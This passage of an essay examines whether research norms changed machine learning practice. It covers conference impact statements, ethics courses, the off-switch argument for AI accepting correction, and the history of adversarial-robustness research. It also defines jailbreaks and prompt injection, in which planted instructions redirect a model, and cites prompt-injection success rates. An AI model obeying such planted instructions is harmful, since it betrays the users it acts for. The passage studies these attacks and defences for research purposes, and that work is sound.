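Ten Nature journals did better with a different checklist, which authors had to complete when they first revised a paper. Hair and colleagues cite research which found that reporting improved significantly compared with similar journals. Authors at that stage have already had encouraging reviews from a prestigious journal and will do a good deal to satisfy the editor. However, the Nature journals did not assign papers at random, and their authors and editors may differ from PLOS ONE's in other ways.

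Danish research on animals gives a further hint about enforcement. Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, examined 250 papers from 2009 and 250 from 2018. The share in which authors stated that they had complied with the law on animal experiments rose from 87.6 to 96.8 per cent. The share in which they mentioned replacing animals, using fewer or treating them better rose from 6.4 to only 18.4 per cent, though the law also requires attention to these aims.

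Kousholt and colleagues attribute the difference to journals enforcing the statement of legal compliance but not the reporting of welfare details. They inferred this without comparing journals with different policies. The compliance statement is also much easier to write, and it tells readers little about how the animals lived.

### Acting before the research is done

Researchers write a conference impact statement after they have finished the experiments. Prunkl and colleagues compare these statements with two earlier kinds of review. University ethics boards approve research on human subjects before it starts, but they mainly consider risks to those subjects, not what others may later do with the results. Funding bodies ask about wider effects at the planning stage, but usually about benefits.

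Asking researchers about risks before they start a project isn't enough by itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research council made nanoscientists list the risks of their projects when they applied for grants. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned effects on the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, the applicants complained that they had no guidance and felt "out of their depth". The few who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

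Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review supplies that kind of help. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described its first year in *Ethics and society review* (2021). Researchers who apply to a large AI grant programme at the university describe in writing the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel of academics from several disciplines responds, sometimes over several rounds, and the researchers can't receive the money until the process is complete.

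The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey afterwards, 58 per cent felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

This is better evidence of a change in research than anything from the NeurIPS statements, but it is still weak. With so few respondents, the true figure could be between 37 and 77 per cent. The researchers judged their own conduct, and nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no review. Expanding the review would also be difficult. NeurIPS received more than 500 times as many submissions in 2025 as the panel had proposals, and no conference could find enough specialists to discuss each one at length.

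### Why some requirements worked better

Four features help explain why the results differ: whether someone can check compliance, what happens to people who ignore the requirement, when it applies, and what the author gains by complying.

| Requirement | Can someone check it? | Penalty for ignoring it | When it applies | Benefit to the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact statement, NeurIPS 2020 | Its presence, but hardly its quality | No publication without one | After the research | Little |
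| Code sharing, NeurIPS 2019 | Yes | None | By the final version | Others use the method |
| ARRIVE checklist, PLOS ONE | Some items, but nobody did | A reminder | At submission | Little |
| Reporting checklist, Nature journals | Probably most items | Paper held up | At first revision | Publication in a leading journal |
| Ethics and Society Review, Stanford | A panel discusses each statement | No grant money | Before the research | Funding and advice |

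Code sharing spread without any penalty for withholding code, so enforcement isn't always necessary. Researchers who release code keep part of the benefit, as the Iowa farmers did with hybrid corn. A frank statement of possible harms benefits its author less and may even give a reviewer a reason to object, which makes it closer to Rogers's preventive innovations. Organisers need a penalty or a reward here to make up for the author's lack of incentive.

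Organisers need something definite to check before they can impose a penalty. ICML's organisers could search reviews for the phrases they had planted, but they have no such test for whether an author has thought hard about misuse. If they rejected papers for shallow statements, they would have to rely on overstretched reviewers who already disagree about scientific quality. Authors would also soon learn what kind of statement avoids rejection.

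These five cases differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most, and only the PLOS ONE trial had a randomised comparison. Most of the evidence on machine learning dates from 2018 to 2021, when NeurIPS received fewer than half as many papers as it does now and authors could not use a chatbot to write their impact statements. The growth in submissions and the arrival of chatbots probably make the statements less informative.

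Of the safety proposals, Hendrycks and Mazeika's request for a measurement of general performance is the most like code sharing. A reviewer can easily check whether the figure is there, and a sceptic can rerun the test. But it benefits the author less than sharing code does, since the figure may reveal that the supposed safety gain came from a more capable model, so a conference would probably have to require it. The X-Risk Sheet is more like the impact statement, which supports Woodside's reluctance to require the sheet from everybody.

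NeurIPS could test whether its requirements change research more when someone checks compliance. Pineau and colleagues describe an earlier experiment at the conference, in 2014, when the chairs had two separate groups review a tenth of submissions to see how often the groups disagreed. The chairs could now tell a random half of authors that somebody may compare their checklist with their paper, then audit an equal number of papers from each half. Auditing one in twenty of the papers accepted in 2025 would mean reading about 265, fewer than one for every two ethics reviewers.

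## Whether courses and textbooks change practice

Courses reach researchers years before conference rules do, while the researchers are still learning what competent work looks like. Authors usually deal with a conference's rules after they have finished their experiments. *Teaching Ethics in Computing*, by Brown, Xie and colleagues, traces at least 40 years of published research on teaching ethics to computing students. Courses on AI safety are much newer, so most of the evidence on whether teaching changes practice comes from ethics courses.

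### What lecturers teach now

The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery), the IEEE Computer Society and the AAAI (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) publish joint guidelines on what a computer science degree should contain. The latest version, CS2023, sets out 270 hours of core material for every student. "Society, ethics and the profession" takes up 18 of those hours, or about 7 per cent, compared with 12 for artificial intelligence and 6 for security. The guidelines also recommend discussing ethical questions within technical subjects. Universities don't have to follow the guidelines, and Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* that no standard for ethics coursework binds every department.

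Some universities now teach AI safety as a subject of its own. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught a graduate course on it in autumn 2025, and Stanford has an introductory course for undergraduates. Students choose these courses, so those who take them are probably more interested in safety than other students.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) designed its online course like a university course, with lectures, readings and assignments, so that lecturers could adopt it. Students write code to defend a model against altered inputs, detect anomalies and find trojans. CAIS also offers a version with discussion groups, mentors and a small stipend. Separately, it offers $2,000 scholarships to students who find a mentor for safety research. CAIS's *Field Building* page lists these programmes but gives no enrolment figures. CAIS's textbook, Hendrycks (2024),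 *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, is for readers without a technical background. One chapter explains why people can't predict how a complex system will behave by studying its parts separately, and why attempts to fix such a system often have side effects.

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a review of the CAIS lectures by an oil and gas engineer, who liked the use of established industrial safety methods but struggled to see how many of the topics related to AI safety. Most of the robustness techniques were for image classifiers, and it wasn't clear how they would apply to much more powerful systems. Woodside, who helped create the course, replied that the techniques could still give insight into what general robustness requires. The engineer had no experience of machine learning and no teacher to ask, so the review is weak evidence about the course, but it does suggest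 that someone can follow each lesson without understanding why it is taught.

### A textbook that redefined the field's goal

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has been a standard introduction since 1995, and more than 1,500 universities have used it. In earlier editions, a designer gives the machine an objective and the machine tries to achieve it as well as possible. In the fourth edition, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig call this the "standard model" of AI and argue that it becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people can't write down everything they care about and a capable machine will pursue whatever they did write down. Russell and Norvig propose that machines should instead try to achieve what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is.

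This uncertainty can give a machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose an action's value to a person could, as far as the machine knows, lie anywhere between −40 and +60 with equal probability. Acting immediately has an expected value of +10, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine waits and lets the person veto the action, the person will allow it 60 per cent of the time, when its average value is +30, and the value is otherwise 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18.

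More generally, if U is the unknown value of the action, E[max(U, 0)] is at least max(E[U], 0). Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The advantage of waiting disappears once the machine is certain of U, and it shrinks if the person often makes the wrong decision.

Companies now train chatbots by a method that partly fits this description, but they didn't get it from the textbook. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained models using people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Developers later applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to language models. They typically fit one model of human preferences and then train the chatbot to score highly on it. The objective comes from people's choices, but developers still train the chatbot as if the score were correct,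 which is close to the standard model.

Research on machines that stay uncertain about what people want has continued on a smaller scale. For *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help someone build a structure in Minecraft without knowing in advance what the person wanted to build. They noted that most earlier work had used only simple settings. Russell co-wrote the paper, so it is poor evidence that his textbook persuaded researchers elsewhere.

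The effect of the new edition may not be visible yet, since an undergraduate who read it in 2021 could still be working on a doctorate. But adoption figures can't show whether students learn the new definition. Most of the technical chapters still begin with an objective that the designer supplies, and a lecturer can teach search algorithms from them without asking where the objective came from.

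### An experiment with a code of ethics

Professional bodies also try to guide people who have already graduated. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the ACM's code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version of it. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

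Everyone then considered 11 situations and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Several situations came from questions that programmers had asked online, and one resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software cheated emissions tests. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any situation, among either students or professionals.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In one situation about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 50 per cent of those who didn't. But the researchers made 22 such comparisons, enough that chance will often produce one gap of this size, and the difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The control group had also just read a reminder about ethics, so the experiment measures what a detailed code adds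 to a general appeal.

Knowing about a scandal was more closely related to what students chose. When the researchers asked afterwards whether students had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen case. None of the 19 had said they would write software to evade a test, and the other students were significantly more willing to do so. McNamara and colleagues suggest that comparing decisions with well-known scandals might work better than a code. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already be more cautious.

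Nobody in the study made a real decision, and there was no follow-up. A few minutes with a code is also far less than a course, so the result is more relevant to conference codes and checklists than to teaching.

### Ethics lessons inside technical courses

Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Toronto include short ethics modules in technical courses. At Toronto, students on an algorithms course learn about fairness and the just distribution of resources, while those designing video games discuss addiction and consent. The University of Toronto's *Initiative trains U of T students to integrate ethical considerations into tech* reports that the programme reached 400 computer science students in its first year, 2020. Four years later, courses with a module had a total enrolment of more than 8,000, though this probably counts some students more than once.

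Kopec, Magnani and colleagues warn in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* that such programmes have become popular much faster than researchers have assessed them. They evaluated their own programme at Northeastern University in Boston. Foster-Hanson and colleagues evaluated a full-semester technology ethics course at another American university. The table compares these studies with Toronto's first evaluation and the experiment with the ACM code.

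| Teaching | Participants | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code, read once | 168 | 78 who saw it, 90 who didn't, at random | Immediately afterwards |
| Two modules, Toronto | 841 | 217 with modules, 624 in another course | End of the study |
| One or two sessions, Northeastern | 189 | Same students before and after | Within two weeks of the last session |
| Semester-long ethics course | 382 | 67 from the course, 315 similar students | End of the semester |

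Diane Horton and colleagues (2022) conducted Toronto's evaluation during the pandemic. Students discussed the design of a contact-tracing system and argued for the interests of a stakeholder assigned by the lecturer, such as a health professional or someone who valued privacy above all. According to *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, six survey questions, with a maximum combined score of 42, measured students' interest in ethical issues and confidence in dealing with them. The average rose from 28.1 to 32.4 among students who had the modules, and from 27.9 to 28.2 among the others.

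A relative gain of about 4 points is substantial, at more than half the typical spread between students. But students in the two courses differed in other ways. For example, women made up 24 per cent of those who had the modules and 38 per cent of those who didn't. The scale also measures how confident students feel, and someone can gain confidence without getting better at noticing a problem.

Some of these changes in attitude were small at Northeastern. On a five-point scale, agreement that technology design involves value judgements at many stages rose from 3.87 to 4.21. Agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice rose only from 4.57 to 4.65, partly because 64 per cent of students had given the highest answer before teaching began.

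Kopec and colleagues also asked students how sure they had been of their choice of degree before they enrolled, an answer that shouldn't have changed. The average answer rose by 0.08 points, as much as the answer about moral implications. When the researchers allowed for this rise, only two of the four attitudes they hoped to change still showed a significant shift. Students agreed afterwards that the module had motivated them to deal with ethical concerns in their careers (4.03 out of 5), but that is a prediction about their own behaviour, made within weeks of the class.

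Northeastern ran its modules with little help from the computer scientists who taught the host courses. Barbara Grosz and colleagues, who described Harvard's programme in 2019, had called the computer scientists' involvement "crucial". Kopec and colleagues conclude that a programme can succeed largely without it, which would make modules cheaper and easier to adopt. But their survey may not capture one drawback, which is that students who see a visiting philosopher teach the ethics while their professor stays out of it could reasonably decide that ethics isn't part of machine learning.

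Students in the more ambitious, semester-long course studied moral theories and past cases of harm, and role-played developers who had to make decisions with little information. At the end, they and a comparison group read about products such as facial recognition software and answered questions on a seven-point scale. Students from the course saw more of a moral issue in the products than the comparison group did (5.77 against 5.20). They also said they would give more weight to society's goals (5.72 against 5.36) and less to the company's (4.74 against 5.13).

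However, Foster-Hanson and colleagues report no significant difference in moral awareness when the description left out the ethical problem. Noticing an unstated problem is the more useful skill, because developers usually face problems that nobody has pointed out to them. The researchers think their sample may have been too small to detect an improvement. They had also planned to compare students before and after the course, but only 33 of those taking it completed both surveys.

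The course also made students more cynical about developers, or attracted students who already were. Their estimate of how much weight developers normally give to their own careers was higher than the comparison group's. This could hinder the spread of norms, because a course can persuade students that they ought to consider society while also convincing them that nobody at their future employer will expect it.

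### From attitudes to later work

Evaluations of ethics teaching mostly measure attitudes. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025) added ethics assignments to three courses at Virginia Tech. They asked students how confident they felt about the subject and whether it belonged in the curriculum. Surveys like this are cheap, and lecturers can run them before the course ends.

Testing what students know takes more work, but researchers can do it with random assignment. In *Ethics vs. Abstraction* (2024), a researcher randomly assigned 85 students to learn a method of sorting data into groups through either a story that raised ethical issues or abstract numbers. The researcher tested all the students on the method and on spotting ethical issues, since an ethics lesson could distract students from the technical content.

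Toronto has come closest to measuring effects on later work. Its team looked at students on internships and research placements, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* describes comparisons with a control group who hadn't taken the modules. According to the abstract in the initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, the team examined in 2024 whether students learned more about ethics on their own, were better at recognising ethical issues at work, and said the modules had helped them. The abstract concludes that modules "can indeed have this kind of positive impact", but that the questions need further assessment.

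Horton made a stronger claim in the university's announcement of a teaching award, saying the team had evidence that students were better able to identify ethical issues in their work. Her colleague Sheila McIlraith said they were "instigating a culture change". The announcement gives one example, a student who organised an event about electronic waste during an internship, but that student was already interested enough to take further courses on ethics. To claim a change of culture, the team would also need to show that employers' products or routines had changed.

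*Measuring the Impact of Ethics Education in a Physics Course* also examined effects at work. About three-quarters of respondents said the course had improved how they interacted with colleagues and made them more confident in resolving ethical dilemmas. Most also said their employer highly valued ethical behaviour, so it is hard to separate the course's influence from the workplace's.

The workplace may well have a stronger influence than courses. Howland studied what had shaped engineering students' views and found that work experience stood out as a source of lessons about professional ethics, followed by academic experience. If the same is true in machine learning, a graduate's first employer could reinforce what a course taught or undo it within months. The Toronto students also returned to the subject in several courses, an advantage most safety courses lack. Even so, a 2023 study by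 the same team suggested that a modest number of modules, spread over a degree, might be enough to sustain students' attitudes and confidence, but it did not show how many it would take to change how they work.

### Recruiting specialists and changing everyone else

A safety course can recruit many specialists even if it only slightly raises each participant's chance of joining the field, as the 80,000 Hours figures for BlueDot Impact suggest.

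A course meant to change ordinary practice has to affect the students who don't change career. Suppose 100 machine learning students take a course on safety, after which five become safety researchers and the other 95 work exactly as they would have done. The course would have changed ordinary practice more if 60 of the students had started testing their models on unusual inputs before release, even if nobody had changed career.

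Recruitment figures can't replace figures on practice, partly because recruiters choose whom to teach. People who apply for a safety course are often looking for a way into the field, whereas a compulsory module also reaches students who find the subject tedious. After the course, a new specialist usually joins an organisation that pays for safety work and has colleagues who will notice if it is missing, while the other students go to employers who may give them no time for it.

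Specialists can still influence everyone else indirectly, by becoming supervisors or reviewers or by writing software that others use. To show that this has happened, researchers would have to study the people around the specialists, such as their students and co-authors, whom BlueDot's career figures don't cover.

A large department could test the effect on ordinary students without waiting for them to graduate. It could randomly choose which sections of a machine learning course get a safety module, then check whether each student tested their final project on unusual inputs without being told to. If 20 per cent of students would do this anyway and the module raised the figure to 30 per cent, a study would need about 300 students in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need somewhat more to allow for students in the same section copying one another.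 Toronto's 2022 evaluation had 841 participants. With the students' permission, the researchers could also look for the same habit in the code and papers the students publish after leaving.

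## Whether adversarial robustness research changed how systems are built

Thousands of machine learning researchers have worked on adversarial robustness, though no course or conference rule required it. Security researchers were already studying how to trick spam filters in 2004, but the subject became popular only about a decade later, after similar tricks worked on deep neural networks, which had recently become the leading method for recognising images.

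### From a curiosity to a research topic

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They found one for every network they studied and every image they tried, and people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits barely readable, but the tailored changes fooled it every time. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data, so the problem wasn't specific to one model.

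The earlier search for adversarial examples was slow, so experiments took a lot of computing time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced it with a single quick calculation. Training a network already involves calculating how its error would change if each of its parameters changed. The same mathematics gives the gradient with respect to the image, which is how the error would change if each pixel changed. Goodfellow and colleagues used this gradient to change every pixel's value slightly in whichever direction increased the error.

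"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that tiny changes to an image can fool a network because networks behave in a largely linear way, so the effects of many small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies 150,000 pixel values by weights averaging 0.01 in size and sums the results. Changing one pixel by 0.007 moves the total by about 0.00007. Changing every pixel by that amount, each in the direction that pushes the total the same way, moves it by about 10.5.

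The quick method also made a defence practical. Goodfellow and colleagues added altered digits to a network's training data, and its error rate on such digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary digits also improved slightly, so at this stage robustness did not seem to require giving up accuracy.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the problem into one formula:

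min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, and D the distribution of such pairs. The model's parameters are θ, and the loss L measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from a set S of permitted changes. S commonly contains every change that alters no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. The inner part of the formula (max) finds the permitted change that increases the loss most for each image. The outer part (min) finds the parameters that minimize the average (E) of this worst-case loss. If S contains only δ = 0, the formula describes ordinary training.

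Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution by repeatedly taking small steps that raised the loss, returning to the permitted set whenever a step left it. For a few images, they restarted this search from 100,000 random points and kept reaching similar losses. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though it isn't a proof. With a ten-step search, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

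Under the strongest attacks they tried, their models correctly classified 89 per cent of handwritten digits and 46 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They published their code and invited other researchers to break the models.

A doctoral student could now state the problem in a line, run experiments on small public datasets and compare the resulting number with everyone else's. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes free software that let researchers run Goodfellow's attack with a single function call. Researchers also didn't need to share a particular worry to work on the problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists stopping real attackers as one reason for the work. Another is that robustness measures progress in a way that is "orthogonal to performance", a claim that later studies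 of safety benchmarks have tested. Hendrycks and Woodside later recommended the same approach to safety advocates.

*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reports that researchers wrote more than 2,300 papers on the security of machine learning in the six years to early 2021.

### Defences that failed when others tested them

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks they test it on, and a weak attack makes any defence look good. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year and reported circumventing seven. ICLR's reviewers had missed that these seven made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which other search methods could still find.

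Specialists responded with a norm called adaptive evaluation, which holds that anyone proposing a defence should test it against an attacker who knows how it works and has designed an attack for it. Researchers began to comply, but often badly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, even though the authors had attempted adaptive evaluations. As with impact statements, reviewers could more easily check that an evaluation was included than judge its quality.

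RobustBench, which Francesco Croce and colleagues launched the same year, took over part of the testing from authors. It runs a fixed set of automated attacks on each model and publishes a ranking. Fixed attacks can't suit every new defence, so the organisers restrict which kinds of model may enter. Its scores are still much easier to trust than the ones authors report for their own models.

Accuracy under attack has risen slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74 per cent on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, up from Mądry's 46 per cent seven years earlier. Ordinary classifiers get nearly all of the unaltered photographs right.

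Adversarial testing became a norm for researchers who write about robustness, but never quite for ordinary practitioners. Someone who proposes a new image classifier can still publish it at NeurIPS without any adversarial test, and few reviewers would notice the omission.

### What companies knew and did

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed someone who built models and someone responsible for security at each of 28 organisations for Microsoft. All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only 5 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem. Three said they secured their models, 22 said they didn't, and 3 gave no clear answer. One security analyst, who was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, said that adversarial machine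 learning "looks futuristic".

Most of the 28 organisations worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government, so companies in general were probably further behind. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, 10 organisations chose poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and two chose adversarial examples. Kumar and colleagues suspect that people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages in 2016. That incident may have influenced these companies' fears more than several years of papers did.

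Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow did not protect models from attack by default, although many security analysts assumed they did, as they would expect of established software. The maintainers could hardly have made robust training the default, because it takes far more computing time and it lowers accuracy on tasks harder than recognizing handwritten digits.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 28.7 per cent claimed some knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The figure among practitioners generally is probably lower, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and an online community for users of a robustness library. About 17 per cent of respondents had seen somebody get round an AI system. Only five described an attack specific to machine learning, and two of those cases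 involved self-driving cars that may simply have made a mistake. In a third, workers who feared losing their jobs to automation sabotaged the data they were labelling.

Organisations had more safeguards if they had experienced an attack or thought one likely. People who knew more about the research also worried more about individual attacks. The survey can't show which came first in either case, but the link with experience is consistent with companies acting when they have a problem and otherwise leaving the subject to academics. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews by Franziska Boenisch and colleagues, which similarly suggest that practitioners knew little about these threats because their employers put functionality first.

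### Whether anyone was attacking

Companies may have had good reason to ignore the research. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers use simple tactics and that security staff therefore give defences against adversarial examples low priority. In a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported searching a public database of AI incidents and finding none caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had failed to classify with confidence in a single month. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and some of the rest used decades-old tricks.

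The talk's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". A successful attack might never reach a public database, and the phishing detector's data included only pages it had flagged as suspicious, so pages that fooled it completely would be missing.

Researchers had also chosen problems that were easier to study than the ones companies have. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues classed 88 as adversarial machine learning. Three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time. Few examined a whole system. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers, some of which don't use machine learning, and a spammer has to get past all of them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already questioned whether the field's standard test applied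 to deployed models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, later set out to measure how far the assumptions behind academic attacks differ from the ways companies use AI.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further and advise most companies against robust models. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, and a robust model loses z in accuracy. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth having only when z is less than p × A. With 95 per cent accuracy and 1 per cent attacks, it must lose less than 0.95 percentage points, and the extra cost of training lowers that limit further.

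Mądry's model classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent for the same network with ordinary training, and it still failed on more than half of those altered by an attack. On those figures, attacks would have to make up about 15 per cent of all inputs before Mądry's model became more accurate overall.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues accept that an attack might cost 100 times as much when a criminal moves money abroad. At that ratio, the robust model in their example could lose almost 48 points of accuracy and still break even. They think cheaper measures, such as redesigning the system around the model, would often work instead.

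The argument still holds in some fields. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical because outsiders can't see inside an intrusion detector or query it freely.

Hendrycks and colleagues had noted the mismatch in 2021 in work on AI safety. They observed that malware has to get past the detector but doesn't have to look almost identical to harmless software, and they urged researchers not to fixate on small, bounded changes.

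### Chatbots bring real attackers

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were sharing jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce material its developer trained it to withhold. Jailbreaking does not require the attacker to compute a gradient. Neither does prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email, and a model reading it on a user's behalf may obey them.

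Frontier labs now report tests against such attacks in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, describes how more than 50 outside experts probed the model for harmful behaviour. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reports how often strong prompt injections succeeded against the model when it was allowed to reason at length. The success rate was about 5 per cent for one attempt, 34 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred, so the single-attempt rate alone would be a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

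Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that research on adversarial attacks is making real progress. Two of the four, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, work at Anthropic. In their view, even the problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved, and language models have made progress harder. The limit on pixel changes gave every research group the same task. Text has no equivalent limit, since any input might be an attack, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. Gradients are also much less useful for searching through words than through pixel values, so human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did.

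It has also become harder to tell whether a defence works. Researchers often ask a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence filters answers in much the same way as the second model judges them, both can miss the same harmful answers, and the defence can still get a nearly perfect score. Outsiders can't easily repeat a test on a commercial model, because companies update their models without announcing it.

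Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they think worst-case security has barely improved. The Opus 4.5 figures are consistent with this view, since a single attempt usually failed but a persistent attacker usually succeeded.

For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend returning to small, precisely defined problems like the one set by the pixel limit. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned against staying with such problems too long. Ten years of work on images gives some support to both views. The shared limit helped researchers expose dozens of bad defences, but it also led many to spend their time on attacks that companies rarely met. Rando and colleagues discuss one reply to their own argument, which is that the work looks harder now because researchers have finally taken on the real problem.

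### Robustness research or computer security?

Red teaming, the security practice of hiring people to attack a product, is much older than adversarial examples. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues described it as standard for critical security software and compulsory for some suppliers to the US government. They named Facebook as the first company with a red team for AI. OpenAI's use of outside experts to test GPT-4 looks much more like red teaming than like Mądry's formula.

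Robustness research contributed more to how labs measure and train models. Labs train models on attacks that have already worked, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with digit classifiers, though without a precise set S to defend against. The field also supplied people, including Mądry, who joined OpenAI in 2023 to lead its team on catastrophic risks. Gray Swan, which robustness researchers at Carnegie Mellon University founded, supplied the prompt injection test in Anthropic's card.

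Adversarial robustness research and computer security were never fully separate. Mądry and colleagues compared their limited attacker to the one cryptographers assume, who can do only a feasible amount of computation. Designing an attack around a known defence, as robustness researchers do, is also ordinary practice in security.

Labs would probably have tested chatbots against attackers even if Szegedy's paper had never appeared, because users were breaking the products in public and red teaming was already familiar. Without the earlier research, though, labs would have had fewer people who knew how easily a defence can look better than it is. Companies changed their practices once the attacks were real, which fits the view that norms follow incentives. They could then draw on existing methods and experts, as Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped would happen if the work was done before a crisis.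 Interviews with the people who set up the labs' first red teams would show how much the incentives and the earlier research each mattered.

### How long each step took

The table applies the four steps from awareness to practice, counting from Szegedy's paper in 2013.

| Step | Evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Heard of it | Researchers: ICLR accepted at least nine defences in 2018. Practitioners: 28.7% claimed knowledge in 2022 | About 4 years for researchers; still a minority of practitioners after 8 or 9 |
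| Say it matters | All 28 organisations said so of AI security in general in 2020 | At most 6 or 7 years |
| Publish on it | More than 2,300 papers by early 2021 | About 7 years |
| Build systems differently | OpenAI published the results of expert attacks on GPT-4 in 2023; little sign of change in most other systems | 9 years at frontier labs |

Papers appeared well before industry was aware of the problem, because the people writing them were mostly not the people deploying models. The last step is also only partly complete. A lab that tests a model and releases it with known weaknesses has changed its procedure, and may have made the model harder to attack, but it hasn't built the robust system that Mądry and colleagues thought was "within reach" in 2017. The nine-year figure leaves out earlier work on spam filters, and counting from 2004 would make it nineteen.

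## Whether fairness research changed how systems are built

Fairness researchers could point to mistakes in deployed systems much earlier than robustness researchers could. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum wrote about bias in computer systems in 1996, but the subject had no regular venue in machine learning until 2014. That year Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a NeurIPS workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency, known as FAT/ML. The workshop became annual and led to a separate conference in February 2018, now called FAccT, which also attracts lawyers and social scientists.

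### A dispute over risk scores

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Some American courts consult such scores when setting bail or deciding on parole. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each reoffended.

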